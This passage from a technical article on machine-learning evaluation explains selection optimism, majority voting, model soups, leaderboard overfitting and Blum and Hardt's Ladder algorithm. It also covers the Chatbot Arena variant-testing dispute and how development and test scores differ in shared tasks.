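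These figures describe the members' scores. The vote has its own validation score, which can be more or less inflated than theirs. For example, suppose the 20 models differ only by luck. They all get the same 210 of the 300 examples right and the same 30 wrong, and each guesses between two labels on the other 60, so each has a true accuracy of 80%. By chance, the top five get an average of 34.7 of the 60 right instead of 30. Their majority vote gets about 38.7 right, because voting amplifies each model's small lean towards the correct label. On new examples the lean disappears and the vote is 80% accurate, no better than a single model.

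| 20 equally good models, 300 examples | Optimism with independent errors (points) | Optimism with 60 guessed examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best model | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Average score of the top five | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Score of the top five's majority vote | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Score of all 20 models' majority vote | 0 | 0 |

With independent errors, the top-five vote is right about 94% of the time on new examples, so there is less room for its score to be inflated. The second case is closer to a real pool of fine-tuned models, which agree on most examples. In that case, the vote's score is more inflated than the best single model's.

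A vote of all 20 models has no optimism in either case, unless the team has already used the validation set to choose the checkpoints. Suppose each seed has ten equally good checkpoints that share 90% of their error variance, and the team keeps the one with the best validation score. Each kept checkpoint's score is then about 1.1 points too high. The score of an equal vote of the 20 kept checkpoints is also too high, possibly by more, because they were all selected for matching the labels of the same 300 examples. The team can avoid this by using the last checkpoint of every run, which Chang and colleagues found to be about as accurate as the one with the best validation score.

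### The persona study

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between an equal vote and a searched ensemble. It describes an entry in a shared task at the 2026 edition of SemEval, an annual set of language competitions. Systems had to decide which of two candidates was more similar to a given story. The development set had 200 examples and the test set had 400.

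The team wrote 31 personas, which are short instructions telling a model to answer as, for example, a literary critic, a taxi driver or a pirate. It ran each persona on three open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, none of which it fine-tuned. This gave 93 predictions for each example, and the equal vote counted all of them.

The searched ensemble had eight members. The team tried combinations of different sizes from 31 candidates, sampling at random when there were more than 50,000 combinations, and chose the size with the highest accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. An equal vote has nothing to fit on the other four folds, so averaging a combination's score over the five folds gives its accuracy on all 200 examples. This kind of cross-validation therefore does not protect against selection optimism.

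| System | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote of all 93 predictions | 75.8 | 70.25 | 5.6 |
| Searched subset of 8 | 82.0 | 70.5 | 11.5 |

The searched ensemble led the equal vote by 6.2 points on the development set, but by only one example out of 400 on the test set. The equal vote's own drop of 5.6 points helps show how much of the searched ensemble's fall had causes other than the search, such as a harder test set or sampling error. Chance alone could explain a drop of that size, because the standard error of the difference between two scores on sets of these sizes is 3.8 points. The searched ensemble dropped about six points more than the equal vote, which is a reasonable estimate of the extra optimism that the search added. The equal vote's development score may also be somewhat optimistic, because the team experimented with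 the personas on the development set.

The search's one advantage was that eight predictions take less than a tenth as much compute as 93. Its accuracy was no better, and the 82% had greatly overstated it.

The study also shows how much shared errors limit a vote. A single persona on a single model averaged 66.0% on the development set. On Gemma 3, single personas averaged 71.9% and a vote of all 31 reached 74.5%. Adding the other two models' predictions raised this to 75.8%. The 18 personas with an analytical framework, such as the literary critic, had slightly lower individual accuracy than the 13 lay personas (71.0% against 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46) and their vote was slightly better (76.0% against 75.3%). Upravitelev and colleagues see this as evidence for diversity, which is plausible, but the two votes differ by less than two examples out of 200.

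### Whether the votes should be equal

Equal weights are the simplest fixed rule but not always the best. For tasks with two labels and independent errors, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives a voter at 80% about 1.6 times the weight of one at 70%. But a team has to estimate p, and with 300 examples, the margin of error around a measured 80% allows a weight anywhere from 1.13 to 1.70. For seeds of one recipe that differ by a point or two, the estimated weights would therefore be mostly noise.

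*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports attempts to weight language models without labels, setting each model's weight at each word by its confidence or by its distance from the ensemble's average prediction. None of these attempts beat an equal average.

There is strong evidence against equal weights when models differ widely in quality. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested a rule that weights nine language models without using labels. The rule reached 76.9% accuracy, 5.5 points above an equally weighted pool and 14.1 points above a majority vote. The best single model, at 75.0%, also beat both equal rules. The weighting rule outperformed equal weighting in 79% of three-model pools and in all seven-model pools. Because it uses no labels, a team can commit to it in advance, as it can to an equal vote. Weighting has less to offer when models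 are similar in quality, as they are when a team repeats one good recipe.

### The best checkpoints to average

Choosing the best checkpoint of each run before combining them can produce a worse ensemble, even apart from any optimism in the validation scores, as Ranjan, Garg and colleagues showed in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024). They trained each model eight times and compared two ways of choosing the number of epochs. The usual way is to pick the epoch with the best validation score for each run separately and then combine the resulting models. Their alternative is to combine the runs after each epoch, calculate the ensemble's validation score, and use the epoch with the best ensemble score for every run.

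Their combined system averaged the weights of all checkpoints up to the chosen epoch within each run, then averaged the outputs of the eight resulting models. It also used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a number fitted on the validation set to correct overconfidence.

The best epoch for the combined system was often much later than the best epoch for a single model. On a set of satellite images with 62 types of land use, the single models had the lowest loss after about two epochs, while the combined system was best after 50. On a set of photographs with about 40% wrong labels, the later epoch made the single models worse but the combination better:

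| Epoch chosen for | Single model's test error (%) | Combined system's test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The single model | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| The combined system | 49.7 | 42.9 |

Ranjan and colleagues call this a post-hoc reversal. They argue that a model keeps learning useful patterns late in training while also memorising wrong labels, and that averaging cancels much of the memorisation. They found that predictions for wrongly labelled training images changed between epochs about twice as often as predictions for the other images. This supports their explanation, because averaging removes unstable predictions more easily than stable ones.

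The effect also occurred in a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 8,850 chat examples with 500 for validation. A single model predicted 32.8% of next words wrongly, compared with 30.2% for a combined system with the usual choice of epoch and 28.9% with the new one. The new choice also improved the MMLU score by more than 1.5 points. For BERT on restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, however, combining reduced the error from 39.4% to 36.2%, and the new choice of epoch reduced it by only another 0.04 points. The benefit is also small when the data are clean or plentiful enough that single models don't overfit.

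Overfitting is common with a few hundred labelled examples, so it makes sense to train the members of an ensemble somewhat past the point where a single model would stop. Picking each member's best checkpoint inflates the score and may also leave the ensemble with members that stopped training too early to benefit fully from averaging. Choosing one common epoch by the combined score still uses the validation set, but it compares only as many candidates as there are epochs.

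### Averaging weights with and without picking

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known test of weight averaging with and without selection. A uniform soup averages the weights of all the fine-tuned models. A greedy soup starts with the model that has the highest validation accuracy, and the others are tried in descending order of accuracy. Each is added only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

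They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, with 72 different configurations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used about 2% of the training images, roughly 25,000, as the validation set.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on the test images | 80.38 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 |
| Average of all models' outputs | 81.19 |
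| Greedy selection, averaging outputs | 81.90 |

Selection clearly helped here. With 25,000 validation images, the standard error of a score is about 0.25 points, and the pool included some poor configurations worth leaving out. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the greedy soup as consistently better than the uniform soup and the individual models.

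The evidence for text is much weaker. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four classification tasks, with 32 configurations for each of the 20 pairs of model and task. The uniform soup never beat the best single model and was often far worse. On paraphrase recognition with the larger BERT, it scored 15.8, compared with 88.8 for the best single model. The learning rates covered a thousandfold range, and models trained with very high rates can end up too far apart to average. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 cases and tied in the others.

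However, they reported these text scores on the validation sets, which had 277 to 1,043 examples. A greedy soup can't score lower than the best single model on the set used to build it. The greedy soup's largest gain, 2.1 points on RTE, amounts to six examples. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a greedy soup would improve a text classifier on new data.

Newer experiments show that the quality of the pool largely determines whether a uniform average is safe. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, averaged four seeds of one recipe for Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. The seeds had a mean accuracy of 92.1% on 743 examples, and the averaged model, or soup, was 0.3 points better (interval −0.6 to +1.3). The soup scored 92.5% and the best seed 92.6%, so averaging roughly matched the best seed without the team having to identify it. For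 another recipe, soups of two seeds gained 1.1 points over their members (interval 0.6 to 1.7).

Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, averaged four 70-billion-parameter models from different developers and tested them on a function-calling benchmark, which measures whether a model issues correct commands to other software. The individual models scored between 54.5% and 78.6%, and a uniform soup scored 68.3%. A soup of members chosen for their complementary strengths scored 78.4%, and tuning the mixing weights raised this to 80.7%. But the researchers chose the members and weights using scores on the same benchmark, so the 2.1-point lead over the best single model is probably inflated. This problem does not affect the uniform soup's poor result.

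A team that wants a fixed rule should therefore combine repeated runs of one good recipe instead of everything it has trained. If some runs fail, it can exclude them by a rule chosen in advance, such as dropping any run more than ten points below the median. Such a rule uses the validation set only to detect large differences, which a few hundred examples can show reliably.

### When most votes are wrong

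Voting amplifies the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If each voter is right 30% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a vote of three is right 22% of the time, a vote of nine 10% and a vote of 25 about 2%. With more possible answers, the correct one will usually win even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered over many values. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more certain to win.

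This limit mattered in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a 2026 competition with 50 very difficult problems that had whole-number answers. Nitarach's system made eight attempts at each problem with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. It solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs and 42 in the best run. The organisers found that at least one of 20 attempts by the same model was right on about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers that lost the vote to a more common wrong one, though some of it comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight.

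Nitarach tried to make the attempts more varied by giving them different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. An equal mix of four strategies solved 38 problems, slightly fewer than the average without them, and each new strategy was weaker on its own in most tests. Nitarach also argues that the errors of repeated attempts were already uncorrelated, based on 19 estimates that were all negative. But the formula for these estimates always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts at one problem, regardless of how many are right. The estimates therefore don't measure correlation, and the attempts may have shared many mistakes.

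In *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, a talk about the same competition, Nakago (2026) used a simulation to show that when the correct answer is in the minority, adding votes drives the score towards zero, which is worse than a single attempt. Nakago suggests comparing the written solutions with each other instead of counting their answers.

Voting can also lower the score when the model is strong and the samples are few. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three answers from one Gemini model scored 77.38, compared with 78.54 for a single call. The runs often misread a scene in the same way, so the majority answer was wrong too.

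Average accuracy can rise despite such losses. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of 198 hard science problems, but overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. This is possible because voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a problem the model gets right 20% of the time, but can raise it by up to 40 points on one it gets right 60% of the time.

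A step that sometimes overrides the vote is also risky because it can replace right answers as well as wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the two kinds of replacement separately on competition mathematics. It finds that the gain from choosing a different existing answer is limited by how often none of the answers is correct.

Voting has the same limit in classification when labels are rare. Suppose nine models each independently recognise 40% of the true cases of a rare label. A majority vote then recognises only 27% of them, although it also raises fewer false alarms. An equal vote can therefore lower macro-F1 while raising accuracy. Without using validation scores, a team can reduce the number of votes required for a rare label until the ensemble predicts it about as often as it occurs in the training data.

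## Submitting to a leaderboard and choosing the final entry

A team can upload its system's predictions for the test examples and learn the score. The first score is a fair measurement, because the team had no access to the test labels. But if the team then changes the system and uploads again, it is using the test set as a second validation set. Its best test score overstates accuracy for the same reason that its best validation score does.

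Steigerwald and colleagues used all five uploads that ChildSafeAds allowed, and they knew the earlier test scores when they prepared each new one. They made the fifth without any new training, by combining the product category predictions from their third upload with the predictions for the other two subtasks from their fourth. They chose these because they had the best test scores so far. The fifth upload averaged 0.708 over the three subtasks, compared with 0.697 for their best earlier upload, and moved the team from fourth place to third.

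Choosing the best score for each subtask separately increases selection optimism. Suppose four uploads are equally good and their errors are independent. On average, the best of the four scores on a subtask is then 1.03 standard errors too high, and so is the mean of the three best scores. If the team had to choose one complete upload, the errors on the three subtasks would partly cancel, and the optimism would be only 0.59 standard errors. The team's four uploads were probably not equally good, so some of the gain may be real.

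A published score can also reveal facts about the hidden labels. The ChildSafeAds organisers published the score of a baseline that gives every example the most common label, which was 0.1274 on the subtask about the type of offer. The score is the average F1 over the labels that occur in the test set. If c of the 503 test examples have the most common label, the baseline's F1 is 2c/(503 + c) on that label and zero on every other. This makes c 172 if four labels occur in the test set and 235 if all five do. The label covers 48% of the training examples, and 48% of 503 is about 240, so it is far more likely that all five occur, including the very rare label "other". Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline scores revealed a label count and that the leaderboard revealed the presence of "other".

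Predicting "other" carries little risk once the label is known to be in the test set. A wrong guess barely lowers the subtask score, and a right one can add 0.2. If the label were absent, predicting it would lower the score by a fifth.

The second-place entry included three labels its author had set by hand. Without them, it would have averaged 0.654 instead of 0.726 and placed sixth. The fourth-place team used one upload to choose between two versions of its system, which raised its score from 0.680 to 0.702. Both teams disclosed what they had done.

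### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine learning competitions, limits the effect of repeated submissions by dividing the test set into a public and a private part. Teams upload predictions for every test example without knowing which part it belongs to. Kaggle shows only the public scores during the competition, then releases the private scores at the end and uses them for the final ranking (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*).

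Suppose a test set has 500 examples, of which 150 are public, and a team uploads 20 equally good systems with an accuracy of 80%. If the systems share 70% of their error variance, the best public score is on average 3.3 points too high. That system's private score is right on average, because the team didn't use it to choose the system. The team will therefore usually see its leading entry's score drop when the private scores are released, even though the entry is no worse than the others.

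Submission caps limit how many candidates a team can compare on the public part. With five uploads instead of 20, the optimism in this example would be 2.1 points. A cap does not limit how many systems the team compares on its own validation set.

Organisers also commonly allow only one or two entries per team in the final ranking. If every entry counted, the ranking would use each team's best result from a long list, which would inflate the private scores too. Among equally good entries, the best of 20 would score too high by an average of 1.87 times the standard error of a single score, compared with 0.56 times for the best of two.

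A team choosing its final entries usually has a validation score and a public score for each system. The public set is often smaller, so its score deserves less weight. With 300 validation examples and 150 public ones, it is reasonable to give the validation score twice the weight of the public score. The public score deserves more weight than this if the team has searched heavily on its validation set and uploaded only a few systems.

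Lack of progress on the public leaderboard is also weak evidence that a team's submissions aren't improving. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company's team saw no improvement on the public problems in the last days of the second AI Mathematical Olympiad, but came first in the final ranking with 34 of 50 problems solved.

### The Ladder

Teams can inflate a public score much further if they use the feedback to build new submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack that needs no model. On a two-label task, the attacker uploads many lists of random labels, keeps every list that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each example. On average, the kept lists match the public labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

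With 300 public examples and 100 random lists, the final list would get about 63% of the public examples right but only half of the private ones. The best single list would get about 57% of the public examples right. An honest team that combines the submissions with the best public scores is doing a milder version of the same thing.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which publishes less feedback:

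1. Choose a margin, such as two points.
2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the leaderboard examples.
3. If this beats the last published error rate by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, publish the old error rate again.

For example, suppose the team's published accuracy is 80% and the margin is two points. If a submission scores 81.3%, the leaderboard reports 80%, so the team learns only that the submission did not improve on the published accuracy by more than two points. If a submission scores 82.7%, the leaderboard reports 82%.

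The algorithm works because most answers contain almost no new information. With a margin of two points, the published error rate can fall at most about 50 times, however many submissions the team makes. This limits the number of possible sequences of answers, and so the number of systems the team could build in response to them. Blum and Hardt add up the probability of a misleading score over all those systems.

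The Ladder's published score is provably close, with high probability, to the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n examples, the error is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Because k appears only inside the logarithm, even thousands of submissions add little error. If the leaderboard instead publishes every score, as is usual, the attack above can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best submission, so teams get no accurate score for the others.

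The guarantee is useless for small test sets. With 20 submissions and 300 examples, Blum and Hardt's bound limits the error only to about 46 points with 95% probability, even with the best choice of margin. Reducing this to five points would take about 240,000 examples. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error would normally be much smaller.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the theoretical guarantee by adding randomness to the algorithm, so that halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many examples instead of eight times as many. Cheating with several accounts remains a problem. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

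Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically. A new submission has to beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between their scores, calculated on the same examples. In the earlier comparison of two models on 300 examples, that margin is 1.8 points. They describe this test as a heuristic, and their proof does not cover it.

Under the random-label attack with 4,000 public examples, the usual system's scores became more inflated as the number of submissions grew. This version of the Ladder inflated scores only about as much as picking the best of the same number of random lists would. It therefore removes the extra inflation that comes from exploiting feedback, but not the ordinary selection optimism that comes from picking the best of many.

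Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle, with a few changes in the top ten. But the public scores in that competition were not inflated, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who use a test set only to check whether a new system scores well above their previous best effectively follow the Ladder's rule. This could explain why reusing a test set often causes less trouble than the theory allows.

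### How much overfitting Kaggle competitions show

Roelofs and colleagues checked how often reusing the public examples led to overfitting in practice. They compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had overfitted the public examples, their public scores would tend to be higher than their private ones.

In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average differences centred on zero and were mostly within two points of it. An average over all submissions could hide inflation in the leading ones, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% by public score. For these submissions, the differences in the four most popular competitions were about one point or less. They found a similar pattern in the 86 competitions that used other metrics, though they could not calculate the random error for those.

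A stricter statistical test, however, found larger gaps between public and private scores than random splitting would produce in most of the four competitions, particularly among the top submissions. The test probably exaggerates the evidence because it assumes each submission had its own random split, although all of them shared one and many came from similar models. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some overfitting may have occurred but that its effect was small.

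The large test sets partly explain this result. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, had 249,344 public examples. The standard error of accuracy on that many examples is at most 0.1 percentage points, so picking the best of 35,247 equally good and independent submissions would inflate its score by only about 0.4 points.

A competition on recognising spoken words is more informative, because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. By the same calculation, the best public score could have been up to 3.6 points too high. But the top submissions scored, if anything, slightly better on the private examples, probably because the submissions differed in quality and made many of the same mistakes, both of which reduce selection optimism.

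The reassurance doesn't extend to test sets of a few hundred examples. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps, and the researchers traced them to problems with the data:

- One had a split that was not random.
- One had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people.
- One had a public set of 90 examples.
- Two had private sets of 209 and 100 examples.

The gap shrank among the very best submissions in these competitions, so Roelofs and colleagues do not count the competitions as cases of overfitting. Their study therefore provides little evidence either way about small test sets. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation needs wider research. The ChildSafeAds test set is about a twentieth of that size, and for a set that small, the selection formula is a better guide than the Kaggle results.

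Roelofs and colleagues also compared scores rather than ranks. When many teams have nearly the same score, their ranks can change a lot between the public and private parts without any overfitting.

In a more recent image classification experiment, Fregonara (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned training settings on the test data and also found mild effects. Tuning inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and in many cases tuning on the validation set selected exactly the same model. The models' ranking did not change, so Fregonara argues that tuning on the test set does not invalidate a benchmark if everyone does it consistently. That condition fails when some participants can test many more candidates than others.

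### Publishing only the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, became the subject of a dispute over this in 2025. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they released. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

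"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a small experiment on Chatbot Arena showing that choosing the best-scoring of several submissions can by itself improve a ranking. Two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, submitted without telling the operators, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The gap between the two versions could partly reflect a real difference in quality, but the gap between the identical copies can only be noise.

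LMArena disputed many of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, noting that the intervals around the two identical copies' scores overlap, as they should. This is true, but a company that publishes the better of two noisy scores benefits from this noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper inconsistently gives about 100 points for only ten variants. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

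The selection formula gives a figure similar to the operator's. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means winning at odds of ten to one, so a score has a standard error of about 6 points with 3,000 votes and about 11 with 1,000. The best of 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each would score about 14 points too high. The best of 27 would score about 13 points too high with 3,000 votes each and 22 with 1,000. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to vary much more than this, which would mean that the variants differ in quality. Much of the gain would then be real, because the company would have found a better model.

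LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as people cast new votes after a model's release. It does eventually, but this can take a while. If a variant is chosen after 3,000 votes and its score still includes them, 60% of the bias remains after another 2,000.

Private testing also lets a company collect the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They also fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

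Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish the scores of all variants, with no option to withdraw them, and set a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. LMArena did not accept the first recommendation. It said that every company could already test as many variants as capacity allowed, and promised to label some scores "provisional" until enough new votes came in.

LMArena, now called Arena, revised its policy in May 2025, about a month after the paper appeared. The rules it published in April 2026 still allow companies to test several anonymous variants and withdraw them. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. A company cannot stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena will publish the score. These rules reduce the bias in the final scores, but readers of the leaderboard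 still can't see how many variants a company tried.

### When a contest rewards variance

A team with only one final entry can also increase its chance of a lucky score by choosing a less predictable system. Suppose a contest has 50 problems. System A solves 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs, and system B solves 38, with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, A beats B about 72% of the time. But the chance of a very high score is greater for B:

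| Score | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 50% | 25% |
| 42 or more | 9% | 9% |
| 44 or more | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 45 or more | 0.04% | 1.0% |

B is more than 20 times as likely as A to reach 45. If 200 teams entered A and 200 entered B, about two B entries would reach 45, with only an 8% chance that any A entry would. The winner would probably be a B team, even though B is the weaker system.

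AIMO 3, the mathematics competition that Nitarach entered, had similar incentives. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that it attracted more than 4,000 teams. Only the top few places won a prize. The ranking changed considerably when the final results came out. Nakago, who took part, attributes this to the high variance of the best-scoring public notebook, which any team could copy and submit. In Nakago's illustration, four of 200 teams with a high-variance system would score 45, and a system with a higher average but less variance would have almost no chance of winning. Nakago gave this explanation after the event, but it fits the arithmetic.

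The variance came largely from the time limit. Systems had five hours for 50 problems, which arrived one at a time in random order. A system could save time by settling easy problems after a few attempts and guessing early on the hardest ones, but it had to judge each problem's difficulty without knowing what would come next. According to Nakago, aggressive time management gave a lower average score and more variance than cautious management.

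The public notebook had a score of 44 in its title. Nitarach built on a pipeline by the same author, and 21 runs of the unchanged system averaged 39.3, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and scores as low as 34. With that average and spread, a run would reach 44 only about once in 350 attempts, so the score in the title may well have been lucky. When Nitarach tried a prompt that told the model to write code first, it scored 41, which looked like an improvement, but two more runs of the same system scored 38 and 34.

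Nitarach describes submissions as lottery tickets and used all 42 that were available. Each run of the unchanged system had about a 5.6% chance of scoring 42, so the chance of doing so at least once in 42 tries was about 91%. But this strategy mainly improves the best public score. The final ranking used separate private problems, on which a submission with a lucky public score has no advantage over other submissions of the same system.

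Nitarach also concluded that mixing several prompting strategies did not improve the chance of a high score, but the published figures don't support this. The mixture averaged about 39.0 with a standard deviation of about 2.0. A normal distribution with those values reaches 42 about 6.7% of the time, slightly more often than the unchanged system. The mixture's average and standard deviation both come from only a few runs, so this difference is not reliable.

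In April 2026, Nitarach gave the top leaderboard score as 46. By Nakago's account, no team reached the 47 needed for the largest prize.

A team that only wants to win should therefore estimate the score it will need and choose the system most likely to reach it. In the example above, that is A if 41 will be enough and B if the team needs 43. If the contest allows two final entries, the team can submit one from each system. A team that plans to use its system after the contest should choose the one with the highest average score over repeated runs.

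Organisers can make this gamble less attractive. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start, so that systems can plan their time, and accepting several answers to each problem, each with a stated confidence. Accepting several answers would reduce the luck of committing to one, but would also make it easier for teams to probe the leaderboard for the correct answers.

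## Finding out why development and test scores differ

When the organisers publish the results, a team has two scores for the same system, and the development score is usually higher. How the team should respond to this difference, called the dev-test gap, depends on its cause. If searching on the development set inflated the development score, the team should search less next time. If the test examples came from a different source, the team needs different training data. If the gap is only noise, the team doesn't need to change anything.

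The gap is a sum of four parts:

development score − test score = luck on the development set − luck on the test set + loss of true accuracy between the sets − gain from later changes

Luck on a set is the system's score minus its true accuracy on examples of that kind. The average luck on the development set is the selection optimism. True accuracy can be lower on the test set because that set covers new topics or has more label errors. The last part covers anything the team changed after scoring, such as retraining on the training and development data together.

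### How large a gap noise can cause

Noise should be checked first, because estimating it takes only the sizes of the two sets. The variance of the gap between the scores is the sum of their variances. With 200 development and 400 test examples at 75% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1875/200 + 0.1875/400), or 3.75 points. If noise is the only cause of the difference, about 95% of gaps fall within 7.35 points of zero, so a gap below about seven points in either direction is unsurprising. If a team also expects selection to inflate the development score by two points, a nine-point drop on the test set is unsurprising too.

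Most of this noise comes from the smaller set, so quadrupling the test set to 1,600 examples would reduce the standard error only to 3.25 points. The standard error of macro-F1 has no equally simple formula, but a team can estimate it by drawing several thousand random samples of its development set, with replacement and of the same size, scoring the system on each and taking the standard deviation of the scores.

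When the development and test sets are large, noise can be ruled out as the cause of a difference between their scores. *Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2025) describes a system that assigns subject headings to library records, with 19,949 development records and 27,998 test records. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right headings are ranked near the top. All four ensembles scored lower on the test set than on the development set, and the best one fell from about 0.64 to 0.57.

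A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 per record, so the standard error of this gap is at most 0.005. The team tried 400 combinations of weights for each simple ensemble, but the best of 400 equally good combinations with independent errors would score only about 0.01 too high. Most of the drop must come from the data or the scoring. The scoring did change, since the team measured its development scores with its own software on predictions in one language, while the competition platform scored test predictions that merged German and English.

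### Comparing the gap with that of an unselected system

If the gap is larger than noise would explain, the team can compare it with the gap for a system it did not choose by development score, such as the last checkpoint of its first recipe. An easy development set or a hard test set changes both systems' scores by roughly the same amount, so the selected system's extra drop estimates its selection optimism. In the persona study, the searched ensemble dropped about six points more than the equal vote.

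The extra drop is also noisy, though less so than the gap. If the two systems differ in correctness on 15% of the examples, the standard error of the extra drop with 200 development and 400 test examples is √(0.15/200 + 0.15/400), or 3.4 points. An extra drop of six points is then suggestive but not conclusive. The average gap across all models in the pool is a steadier reference than the gap of any single model.

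The comparison can mislead in two ways. If the team also tuned the reference system on the development set, the excess will be too small. If the test examples really are different, the two systems' scores may drop by different amounts for that reason alone. A large ensemble could handle a new topic better than a single checkpoint, which would hide some of the optimism in the ensemble's development score.

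### Gaps by language in SemEval-2026 Task 9

SemEval-2026 Task 9 shows how the gap between development and test scores varies when one team repeats the same routine many times. Its first subtask was to decide whether social media posts in 22 languages express polarisation, meaning hostility or sharp division between groups (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 9*). The development sets had 100 to 349 posts per language and the test sets 809 to 3,147. Each participant could make up to 999 submissions in the development phase but only five in the test phase, of which only the last counted.

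Kianimoghadam Jouneghani (2026), in *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, started from the same multilingual model for every language and tried 4 to 13 models or ensembles per language. An alternative generally had to raise development macro-F1 by at least two points to replace the first model. The table shows macro-F1 on a 0 to 100 scale for ten languages. The standard errors are estimated from the published test results, assuming that posts are independent.

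| Language | Development posts | Development score | Test score | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 332 | 67.0 | 71.1 | +4.1 | 5.1 |
| Telugu | 118 | 85.6 | 88.9 | +3.3 | 3.0 |
| Burmese | 144 | 85.9 | 88.7 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Polish | 119 | 78.3 | 80.6 | +2.3 | 3.9 |
| German | 159 | 74.0 | 71.0 | −3.0 | 3.8 |
| Punjabi | 100 | 83.0 | 76.8 | −6.2 | 4.5 |
| Persian | 164 | 89.7 | 83.1 | −6.6 | 3.6 |
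| Urdu | 177 | 82.8 | 75.1 | −7.7 | 3.7 |
| Italian | 166 | 69.3 | 61.5 | −7.8 | 4.0 |
| Hindi | 137 | 88.8 | 80.3 | −8.5 | 5.0 |

Six other languages changed by two points or less, and Odia, Hausa and Turkish fell by two to four points. On average, these 19 languages fell by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.9.

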